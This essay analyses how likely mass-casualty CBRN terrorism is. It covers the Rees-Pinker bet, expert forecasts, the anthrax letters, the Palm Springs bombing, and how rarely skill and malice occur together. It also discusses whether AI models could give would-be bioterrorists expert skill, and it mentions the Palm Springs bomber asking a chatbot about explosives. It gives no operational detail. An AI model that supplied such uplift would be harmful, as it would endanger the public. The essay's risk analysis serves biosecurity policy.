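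Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on how to settle their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not (Ridley, 2024). They took this test from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Ridley, a science writer who thinks the virus came from the laboratory, expected Pinker to win but thought Rees should. The question closed with the answer no, so Pinker won.

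The test was clear, but it measured what agencies were prepared to say in public. Ridley checked the list and found that most agencies had expressed no view. China's was never likely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and England's had been abolished. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and accepted that winning it did not answer the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought the odds had come to favour a leak. So as the deadline approached, both men leaned towards thinking that Rees had been right about the facts, but they could see that Pinker was going to win the bet.

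The scientific dispute over the pandemic's origin continues. In 2026 Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises doubtful medical claims, held that a natural origin was much more likely. Weissman (2026), in a critique of the theory that the pandemic began at a Wuhan market, considered a laboratory origin much more likely.

Rees was wrong about terrorism whether or not the pandemic began in a laboratory, because an escape would have been an accident. His bet combined attacks and accidents, so he could win it without a terrorist attack. A laboratory origin would be important evidence about research safety and about how many people one release can kill, but not about how many people want to release a pathogen on purpose.

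### What a missed forecast proves

The usual way to weigh evidence like this is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two hypotheses. No terrorist is known to have killed thousands of people with a CBRN weapon in the 25 years since autumn 2001. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of 25 years without such an attack would be 0.99²⁵, or 0.78. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 0.975. The likelihood ratio is 0.975/0.78, or 1.25, so this record favours the lower figure only slightly.

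They are much stronger evidence against a high risk. The table shows what happens to someone who begins by thinking three rates equally likely.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 25 years without an attack | Probability of this rate beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 33% | 4% |
| 1% | 78% | 33% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 33% | 53% |

This person has nearly ruled out the highest rate but learned very little about which of the other two is right. Their average estimate falls from 3.7% a year to 0.9%. They would need about 250 quiet years to favour 0.1% over 1% by ten to one.

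Lugar's 50% over five years works out at about 13% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 20 years without any of the four kinds of attack would be only 6%, so the sceptics are right about his headline figure. The estimate for biological weapons does a good deal better. A median of 10% over five years is about 2% a year, and at that rate there would be a 66% chance of 20 years without a major biological attack. The part of the survey that bears most directly on the worry about AI is therefore the part that the record has damaged least. (It also concerned attacks with "numerous fatalities", which could mean far fewer than thousands.)

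Booker and colleagues are harsher, calling the experts' predictive ability poor and arguing that, to predict well, the vast majority should not have given answers above 10%. This is fair to the people who said 60% or 90%, but less fair to someone who said 15%, since that person put the chance of no attack at 85%. Purely as an illustration, Booker and colleagues also updated the experts' answers about a nuclear attack to account for the years without one. The average for a five-year period fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

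### Whether the experts were too pessimistic

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts of largely independent events. Lugar's eight questions about attacks are not enough, because they cover overlapping periods and the attacks would share some causes. An expert who misjudged al-Qaeda would have got most of them wrong.

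Lugar also asked the experts how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their answers are better evidence, though people cite them less in arguments about terrorism. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea is known to have acquired them, with its first test in October 2006. The experts were close for the first five years, but their error grew with time. Only 8 of 77 expected fewer than two new nuclear states within ten years, and only 3 of the 63 who gave a twenty-year forecast expected fewer than two by then.

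Bad luck is a less plausible explanation here than it is for the attacks, because nearly all the experts were wrong in the same direction. They seem to have overestimated how quickly dangerous weapons spread. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), written as the first deadline approached, one of them described the group's findings as pessimistic.

The choice of experts may be part of the reason. Lugar had co-written the law that paid for securing and destroying Soviet weapons. He picked people whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to the problem. About 79% of them thought their own country was spending too little on preventing the spread of weapons, and none thought it was spending too much. People who have devoted their careers to a danger probably know more about it than others, but they are also likely to have found it especially worrying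 in the first place.

Knowledge of a subject does not reliably make people better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, on 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

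This record is a good reason to lower an estimate from a poll of security experts, particularly one that looks ten or twenty years ahead, but it is hard to say how far. The record would support moving from 13% a year to 1% or 2%, but it does not show that the right figure is one in a million. It also cannot establish whether the AI forecasts that are still open are right, which different people made using different methods.

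### The possible and the plausible

In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), April Arnold and Al Mauroni believe that American policy is repeating the mistakes of the years after 2001. They say discussion of CBRN weapons has become too fantastical to be serious. Hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons fill the headlines, while Russia uses the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare.

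They see a cycle in US policy. After the September 2001 attacks, people from neighbouring or unrelated fields produced one untested scenario after another and drowned out the specialists. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq, policymakers lost interest, even though Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran went on developing or using them. Each new attack then caught US officials unprepared, so they improvised a response, and a commission investigated why they had not been ready.

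Arnold and Mauroni also think the government has been getting rid of the people who could correct this. Congress ended an annual report on countering these weapons in 2013, the Defense Department closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a regular conference of technical and policy staff stopped after 2023. They want decisions based more on data about how countries and groups are using such weapons now.

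The 2008 commission is a good example of what Arnold and Mauroni object to. Its members had plenty of evidence that an attack was possible, but they published "more likely than not" without showing how they reached that estimate. Lugar's survey fits the criticism less well. Many of his respondents were the kind of specialists Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to listen to, and they were too pessimistic as well.

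People who worry about AI can reasonably reply that an attack is worth preparing for even if it is improbable. A 0.1% annual risk of an attack that would kill a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and at that risk 25 years without such an attack would be unsurprising. They can also point out that for most of those years would-be attackers had no AI system that could answer difficult questions about laboratory work, and that data on the weapons people use now cannot reveal an ability nobody has used yet. Some preparations, such as a hospital's ability to recognise an unusual outbreak early, are useful whether the pathogen came from a foreign army or someone's garage.

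The reply works only for people who will state a probability and defend it. The record cannot show whether the risk is 0.1% a year or 0.001%, though the first would mean a hundred times as many expected deaths. Arnold and Mauroni are right that money and attention are limited, and a government cannot fund a defence against every scenario that the record does not rule out. To choose between those two estimates, it needs evidence about what real attackers have wanted and been able to do.

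## The anthrax letters and the Palm Springs bombing: motive and ability in real attackers

A mass-casualty attack requires someone who both wants to kill many people and is able to. Two American cases combined motive and ability differently. Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, worked on anthrax for more than 20 years, and the FBI held him solely responsible for the letters that killed five people in 2001. He had rare skill but, if the FBI was right, did not want deaths for their own sake. Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 and killed only himself. He believed that people would be better off not existing, which could justify killing almost anyone, but he had much less ability than Ivins.

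### The case against Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters went out in two batches, in September and October 2001, to news organisations and two senators. They killed five people and sickened 17 others, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and the powder contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms.

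Investigators traced the anthrax to a flask that Ivins was responsible for at an Army research institute in Maryland. Security records show that he spent more than 31 hours in the secure laboratory on nights and weekends that September, compared with a couple of hours in a typical earlier month. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, near an office of a college sorority that Ivins had been obsessed with for decades. Ivins was also one of the country's leading anthrax researchers. When investigators asked a microbiologist at another Army site who else might have had the skill and equipment, he listed about a dozen people. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek charges.

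The Department of Justice thinks that Ivins acted mainly to save his career. In the summer of 2001, one anthrax vaccine was failing its potency tests, critics were blaming it for the illnesses of Gulf War veterans, and his managers were considering moving him to work on another disease. After the attacks, the government quickly approved the vaccine, and he received an award for his work. The Washington Times (2011) reported that a panel of experts, who reviewed his psychiatric records on a judge's orders, concluded that he wanted revenge and personal and professional validation.

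The letters fit a motive of this kind better than a wish to kill as many people as possible. The first batch told readers to take penicillin, and the second said the powder was anthrax. A sender who wanted the most deaths would not have warned the victims. But the powder in the second batch was much purer and more dangerous than in the first, so the sender was at least willing to kill.

Several people who knew Ivins or worked on the case doubt that he did it. Gerard Andrews, his boss at the time, said in ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* that Ivins had no reason to fear for his job. Ivins worked mostly on a newer vaccine, for which the Pentagon had approved a year's funding and planned to spend more than $15 million over five years. *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011), a post on the blog emptywheel, disputes another part of the supposed motive, that Ivins chose the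 two senators because they were Catholics who supported abortion rights. That theory relied mainly on his wife's beliefs.

The physical evidence has gaps too. A National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). *Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, later criticised the FBI's statistics but took no position on who was guilty. The FBI found no anthrax in Ivins's home or cars and could not prove that he drove to Princeton. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link Ivins to the powder, told ProPublica that she would have voted to acquit him. The FBI had earlier spent years wrongly pursuing another former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually paid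 him $5.8 million.

None of this clears Ivins. The committee did not consider handwriting, behaviour or other traditional evidence, and according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, the FBI replied that its case had never rested on the science alone. The night hours and the mailbox are still hard to explain away, but no jury heard the evidence.

These doubts affect the evidence about motive more than the evidence about ability. The suggested motives of career, revenge and validation apply only if the sender was Ivins. The anthrax was a laboratory strain, so whoever sent it probably had access to a laboratory culture or to someone who did. How much skill the sender needed is less certain. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee could reach "no significant conclusions regarding the skill set of the perpetrator".

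### The bombing in Palm Springs

The Department of Justice describes the Palm Springs bombing in a June 2025 press release, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Bartkus drove a car bomb to the clinic on 17 May. The explosion killed him, destroyed the clinic's building and damaged others nearby. It also injured four people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The press release attributes the attack to his belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

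Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with 270 pounds of explosive material. The two had met in online forums for people opposed to having children, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Park allegedly stayed with Bartkus for two weeks in early 2025, and the two ran experiments in a garage. Relatives knew about the experiments but did not report any concerns to officials.

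Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus looked up how to make powerful explosions three days before Park arrived, almost four months before the attack. But they do not show that the AI gave him any uplift. Investigators could not conclusively establish what was in the bomb, so it is hard to tell whether he followed the chatbot's advice. If the allegations are true, Park's help mattered more, because Park provided the materials.

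Bartkus also did not act like someone trying to kill as many people as possible. He attacked a fertility clinic, an obvious target for a man who objected to births, but a crowded place would have offered many more victims. The low death toll may have been partly luck, since the FBI director said the bomb could have killed innocent people.

### Pure evil and pure capability

People who imagine terrorists tend to simplify them in two ways. The psychologist Roy Baumeister described one in *Evil* (1997) as the "myth of pure evil", the belief that wrongdoers hurt innocent people for pleasure. He found that most real perpetrators believe they are answering a wrong, defending their pride or serving a good cause, and that few enjoy cruelty. People who apply the myth to terrorism picture an attacker who wants as many deaths as possible and will choose whatever weapon kills the most.

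Most terrorists have aims other than mass killing. Brian Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, wrote in the 1970s that they wanted a big audience rather than a big death toll. A group with political demands can lose supporters if it kills too many people. Jenkins later accepted that some terrorists, jihadists in particular, wanted both.

The political scientist Max Abrahms doubted that even political demands explain much. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he reasoned that people who cared mainly about such demands would abandon tactics that kept failing and disband once they had won or clearly lost. Many groups do neither, and many recruits join because friends or relatives are members. Abrahms concluded that people become terrorists largely for companionship. Gwern Branwen's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* similarly describes terrorism as a way of socialising or seeking status.

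This theory is better at explaining why people join a group than which weapons the group chooses. Most of Aum Shinrikyo's followers presumably joined for spiritual or social reasons, but Shoko Asahara decided which weapons the cult would try to make.

Analysts who believe in pure evil overestimate intent. Suppose a country has 1,000 violent extremists, of whom ten would be willing to use a weapon that killed thousands of people. An analyst who assumes that all 1,000 would use it will overestimate the number of attempts, and therefore deaths, by a factor of 100.

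The second simplification is the purely capable attacker, who can carry out any plan. Real attackers are often clumsy. David Manheim told Transformer that even Aum, despite its money and scientists, had not worked out where and how to release its sarin. Transformer reports that a better-executed attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands.

Assuming competence leads analysts to overestimate the chance of success, especially when a plot has many stages. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing them all is 35%. At 70% a step, it is under 3%. (Attackers can sometimes retry a step, which improves their chances but takes time and risks discovery.)

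An analyst who knows that most terrorists are neither intent on mass killing nor very competent may dismiss the few who come close to being both. Asahara wanted mass death, and the September 11 hijackers were patient and disciplined. The deadliest attacks account for so much of the total harm that an analyst who is right about 99 attackers in 100 can still be badly wrong about the number of deaths.

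Ivins's case shows how easily people can miss an exception they know personally. The best man at his wedding said he "wouldn't hurt a fly". He played the organ in church and juggled on a unicycle. When the FBI needed someone to examine the powder from one of the letters, Ivins was among the first people it asked. Nancy Haigwood, a scientist he had stalked years earlier, thought of him at once when the FBI appealed for help and phoned in his name, but investigators took years to concentrate on him.

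*Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) says the court-ordered panel concluded that Ivins's long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance. But the panel did not describe a typical bioterrorist for employers to look out for. None of its members believes that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). There have been so few cases that any profile would be based mostly on Ivins.

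### How rarely skill and malice meet

Sceptics often make their case by multiplying two probabilities. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the skill to make a biological weapon, and 1 in 10 million has the intent to kill on a huge scale. (These round numbers are illustrative, whereas Righetti tries to estimate intent from evidence.) If skill and intent are independent, meaning that people with the intent are exactly as likely as anyone else to have the skill, the share of people with both is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 1 in 10 billion. In a world of about 8 billion people, that is 0.8 people on average.

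If skill and intent are not independent, the share of people with both is the share with intent multiplied by the proportion of that group who have the skill. The result depends heavily on that proportion.

| Relationship between skill and intent | People with the intent who also have the skill | Share of everyone with both | Average number in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative: those with the intent are ten times less likely to have the skill | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |
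| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| Positive: those with the intent are ten times more likely to have the skill | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| Everyone with the intent has the skill | All | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

The positive relationship in the table has a correlation coefficient of about 0.00009, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. No survey could detect a correlation that small, yet it produces ten times as many dangerous people as independence would. Someone who finds that education and violence are "basically uncorrelated" in the general population has therefore learned almost nothing about the dangerous people.

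The figure for skill is also very uncertain. Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70. One in 1,000 Americans would be about 340,000 people, more than ten times the highest of these figures and thousands of times the lowest.

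Sharkey and Montague disagreed partly about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Ivins's case suggests that people might not, since the rules let him work alone and his hours looked suspicious only when investigators reviewed them later.

Steven Pinker relied on the rarity of people with both motive and ability when he bet against Martin Rees. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he adds the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that the more powerful a technology is, the more people are needed to turn it into a weapon. A lone genius would have to recruit helpers, any of whom might refuse or go to the police. This is a good reason to expect fewer attacks than the multiplication implies, but people who know about a plot don't always stop it. Park allegedly helped Bartkus, and the relatives who knew about the experiments did not report them. An AI adviser could also replace some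 of the helpers, as it might have done for Aum.

If the government's account is right, Ivins's skill and motive both came from his job, which is a problem for anyone who assumes the two are independent. He had learned to handle anthrax over a career spent working with it, and he wanted an attack because that career seemed to be in danger. Among people like him, skill and motive may be positively correlated.

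### If AI supplies the skill

Holden Karnofsky hypothesizes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that an AI model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make and use them. He describes one way to estimate this effect in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which is to ask how the risk of catastrophes similar to past ones would change if more people were able to cause them.

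The anthrax letters show how badly an analyst can go wrong by simply scaling up the past rate. Suppose the dozen people on the Army microbiologist's list were the only ones capable of the attack. One attack in the 25 years since 2001 would then be a rate of one per 300 person-years, about 100,000 times the rate at which Sageman found people in the West becoming jihadist terrorists. If AI gave a million more people the same ability, that rate would produce more than 3,000 attacks a year.

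That is absurd, partly because the list was incomplete and one attack is a tiny sample. The calculation also assumes that the newly capable people would be as dangerous as those who already had the ability, but hardly any of them would be motivated to rescue a failing anthrax vaccine.

It makes more sense to start with the people who already want to kill and ask how many of them would gain the skill from AI. Dario Amodei does this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026. He suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today is probably disciplined and highly educated, with a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks both the skill and the discipline. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a virologist with a PhD.

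In the table, AI would move the world from the first row to the last, raising the average number of people with both skill and intent from 0.08 to 800. That is a 10,000-fold increase. If skill and intent had been independent, the increase would have been 1,000-fold and the final number the same, because once everyone has the skill only intent matters. So the sceptics' observation that skill and intent rarely meet does not count against Amodei, because the rarer the combination is now, the more AI could increase it.

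However, the last row assumes that AI gives the skill to everyone with the intent, which goes beyond Amodei's evidence. He reports that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree in a field other than biology through the whole process. If one in 20 of the people with the intent had such a degree, AI would add 40 capable people to the world rather than 800.

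Direct tests on novices have been less alarming. Transformer describes an experiment in which the non-profit Active Site asked 153 people with little experience to attempt biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use a leading AI model from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But only about four or five people in each group succeeded, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and AI models have improved a good deal since then.

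Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has most of what an attack requires, and so would need less help from an AI system. Amodei gives this danger only one sentence. The danger deserves more attention if the government is right about Ivins, because then the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from a trained insider with a grievance.

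### What terrorists' education shows

Many terrorists are well educated, which is surprising if ability and motive are negatively correlated. Peter Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists and found that everyone who had masterminded one of the five attacks they examined had a university degree. In *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 terrorists of various ideologies. Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university.

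Amodei replies that the people who succeed at something difficult will be capable, even if most of those who want to do it are not. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack, and 100 of them have degrees. If one in five of the graduates succeeds and one in 300 of the others does, 20 graduates and three non-graduates will succeed. A researcher who studied only the successful attackers would find that 87% had degrees, although only 10% of those who wanted to attack did.

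This reply works well against Bergen's study, which covered only people involved in five major attacks that went ahead. It works less well against the finding about engineers. Difficulty might explain why attackers are educated, but it does not obviously explain why so many are engineers, since many of the attacks terrorists favour need no engineering. Gambetta and Hertog attribute the pattern partly to graduates' disappointment with their careers and partly to a liking for order and certainty. If they are right, people with some kinds of training are more willing to join violent groups, and the correlation may be positive for those kinds of training.

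Militant groups also select their members, and often recruit educated young men, so a group's membership reflects what its leaders were looking for as well as who wanted to join. Amodei's argument is mainly about lone attackers, who don't go through this selection.

Neither study offers much evidence about biology. An engineering degree shows that someone can learn difficult technical material, an ability that might help them follow an AI system's advice, but it gives them no practice in a microbiology laboratory. The findings fit Amodei's prediction about people with science or engineering degrees better than his picture of the disturbed loner. They suggest that some of the people who might benefit most from AI already belong to violent groups.

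### Whether advice is enough

Most individual attackers are disturbed people, and few of them may have the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI system guiding each step. They may also not want to use a disease, because it could infect them, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Amodei calls this kind of doubt the best objection to his own argument.

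Tests of AI models can easily leave this out. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that would recruit "determined, reasonably talented people" and see whether they could make a weapon with an AI system's help. That would measure what determined people could do, but not how many violent people are determined. If one in 20 of the 800 people in the table's last row had enough patience, 40 would remain, before allowing for talent or luck.

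The Bartkus case is some evidence against this objection. He spent nearly four months on his plan, longer than one would expect of an impulsive loner, though he probably had a friend's help and encouragement for part of that time. Amodei's own example is the September 11 hijackers, who put a great deal of time and effort into their attack. But they had an organisation behind them, so they are weaker evidence of what a person would do alone.

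Skilled people do not always choose the weapon they know best either. In 2008, as the FBI closed in on him, Ivins threatened to kill colleagues and others who had wronged him, and said he would go out in a "blaze of glory". The FBI found three handguns in his home, and the panel thought that only his involuntary commitment to psychiatric care had prevented a mass shooting. Ivins was one of the world's leading experts on anthrax, yet he apparently planned to use a gun. Investigators were watching him by then, so a gun may have been his only practical choice, but the same is true of many attackers.

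Advice may also fail to supply judgement. If Ivins sent the letters, he used anthrax from a flask under his own control and posted them beside an office of the sorority he was obsessed with. W. Russell Byrne, another of his former bosses, told ProPublica that the strain pointed straight to their institute, which he counts as a reason to think Ivins innocent. It could also mean that a brilliant scientist can be a careless criminal. Ivins still stayed free for almost seven years, while investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the case. An attacker does not need good judgement about everything, and an AI system could point out some obvious mistakes.

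Amodei thinks it would be unwise to rely on violent people's impatience or preference for other weapons, because these can change without any new technology. He points out that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and copied one another, and that mass shootings later became more common while serial killing declined. He would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he thinks the risk over a few years, among millions of people, is serious. If he is right that attackers copy one another, the number willing to use a disease could rise quickly after one well-publicised success, and their present preference for guns and bombs would be a poor guide to what they would do next.

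## Attackers who might want human extinction

People who want to kill thousands usually still want some people to survive, but a few do seem to have wished for human extinction. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines whether such people could succeed. It covers violence by non-state groups or individuals that might cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Zachary Kallenborn, who works on unconventional weapons at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Gary Ackerman, who has studied terrorists for decades, began as sceptics and mostly remained so. They concluded that the chance is extremely low in the near to medium term, but not zero.

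### Three ways to endanger everyone

Terrorists could try to kill everyone themselves, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call an existential attack. They think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that a small group could even plausibly use this way, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. A group couldn't get enough nuclear weapons, so it would have to trick nuclear states into fighting each other. Success would depend on how those states' leaders reacted, and the trick would probably work only during a crisis. Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider self-replicating nanorobots and a superintelligent AI, meaning one that is better than people at every cognitive task. Neither existed in 2023, so they put the immediate risk at zero, but they expected it to rise as soon as someone built one.

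Terrorists could also sabotage humanity's defence against some other danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an existential spoiler. Their shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, gives an imaginary example. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a cult leader drives a truck bomb to the launch pad of the rocket meant to deflect it. Only about half the explosives go off, but the repairs will take three weeks, which is too long. Many terrorist groups could manage a truck bomb, but the attack would end humanity only if an asteroid happened to be coming and no other rocket was ready. If terrorists bombed a climate summit instead, leaders could hold another one a few weeks later.

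The last possibility, systemic harm, does not require anyone to want extinction. A terrorist attack might lead governments to ban a whole area of biology, leaving scientists without the tools to stop a natural pandemic. Governments might spend so much on counterterrorism that they neglect other dangers, or remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt terrorists with it. The invasion of Iraq is a reason to take overreaction seriously, although it came nowhere near threatening humanity.

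These possibilities require different amounts of skill and luck. A crude assassination could start a war between great powers, but only in very unusual circumstances. An attack that depended less on circumstances would take far more skill. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry more about spoilers than direct attacks because a group with ordinary abilities could carry out a spoiler. They also find that the ambitions of groups interested in mass destruction have far exceeded their abilities. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, looked for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

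### Saying it, wanting it and working for it

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three beliefs that could lead a group to attempt an extinction-scale attack. The first is that this world must end so that a better one can replace it, and the second is that nature would be better off without humans. The third is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that reducing suffering matters more than anything else. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that the theory seems to imply that killing everyone painlessly would be right, since the dead cannot suffer. Smart meant this as an objection, and Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted the idea.

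In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2016) surveys much the same ideologies, adds people with private grievances, such as school shooters, and proposes a test. Suppose everyone on Earth had a button that would destroy humanity. Anyone who pressed it would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. Neither al-Qaeda nor the North Korean government would press it, because both want to change the world and go on living in it. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction.

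Several of the best-known examples had one of the lesser aims. The table draws on Torres, on Kallenborn and Ackerman, and on *who shapes global risk*, an online forum essay that reviews this research.

| Person or group | Aim | Who was supposed to survive | How far they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | A world war, with a new order afterwards | The cult | Made sarin and killed people with it |
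| RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s | Killing nearly everyone and repopulating the Earth | A few environmentalists | Planned a biological attack |
| The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American far-right militia | A race war that would hasten the return of Christ | White people | Turned to terrorism |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Human extinction, to save nature | Nobody | Published a manifesto |
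| Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school gunmen | Killing all of humanity, according to his diaries | Nobody | Killed 13 people with his accomplice |
| The Palm Springs bomber | Believed it was best not to exist | Nobody | Bombed one clinic |

The three groups that expected survivors all moved towards organised violence. Those whose beliefs allowed for no survivors either only wrote about extinction or carried out a much smaller attack. Six famous cases can't establish a rule, but they show that people described as wanting to destroy the world can be very different from one another.

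Specialists disagree even about whether Aum wanted human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, write that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause extinction. According to *who shapes global risk*, Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of the cult, concluded that they expected to survive an apocalypse started by others and then hold power in Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman think Shoko Asahara meant to start an apocalyptic war himself and emerge from it as a new Christ. Asahara and his followers may have believed different things, but only Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe Aum as trying to kill everyone.

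People who talk about the end of the world may not want it. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity a virus, but its subtitle is "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, so it may not be entirely serious. The religion scholar Justin Meggitt argues in *The study of terrorism and the problem of “apocalyptic”* that terrorism researchers take such language too literally. People can hold apocalyptic beliefs superficially or only now and then, and some groups become most violent when those beliefs are fading and members are leaving. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end for generations without attacking anyone.

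Meggitt also describes a scholar who attached great importance to a line from the Book of Revelation in the manifesto of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. The 1,518-page manifesto quotes Revelation only once. Meggitt would like researchers to stop using the word "apocalyptic" about terrorism altogether, although he accepts in his longer paper, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020), that they probably won't.

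A list of people who have spoken of killing everyone can also undercount those who want to. The philosopher Simon Knutsson commented that Torres's survey of such people seems to leave out anyone who keeps the wish secret. A careful attacker would have every reason to do so. The survey therefore includes some people who would never act and omits others who might, so the number of people it lists is a poor measure of the danger.

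Torres's button test also can't show whether someone who wishes for extinction intends to bring it about. Pressing the button takes one second, requires no skill, money or helpers, and leaves no time for second thoughts. Someone who would press it in a rage might not spend five years trying to build it. Of the cases in the table, only Aum is known to have worked towards its aim for years.

### Why past terrorism is a poor guide

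People could never find human extinction in their historical record, because they must be alive to examine it. This is an example of an observation selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of very destructive events.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors only one time in ten. On average, 500 planets escape the catastrophe and 50 of the others have survivors. Only 9% of these 550 planets have a catastrophe in their past, although the risk was 50%. If the catastrophe never left survivors, no planet that was still inhabited would have one in its past, whatever the risk was, so Laplace's rule and the rule of three are no use for estimating the risk of extinction.

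Physicists have avoided the problem for some natural dangers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers cosmic events that could destroy whole planets. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so the date when the Earth formed puts an upper limit on their frequency. A similar check isn't possible for the weapons that might end humanity, because they are far too recent.

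However, the selection effect hides only attacks that kill everyone. A terrorist attack that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of witnesses, and no attack has come close to that. This is good evidence that terrorists have so far been unable to kill on that scale, but it does not show what they could do with better tools.

Past rates also leave out people who might do far more harm than they intended. Someone who released a contagious disease to kill a particular enemy, or to bring down civilisation while a chosen few survived, could misjudge how far it would spread. The death toll could exceed what they planned by billions, which could not happen with a bomb. Suppose that for every attacker who wanted extinction there were 100 who wanted to use a disease for some lesser purpose, and that both kinds were equally capable. If one in 100 of the lesser attacks got completely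 out of control, an estimate that counted only people who want extinction would miss half the combined risk of extinction from the two groups.

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) makes a similar point about accidents. If 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade, the chance that none of them would press it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The button and the numbers are hypothetical, so the example shows only how quickly small individual risks add up.

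Another approach is to extrapolate from small attacks, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did using the power-law exponent that Clauset and colleagues had found for chemical and biological attacks. With that exponent, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^−0.5, so about 1 attack in 71,000 would kill more than 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

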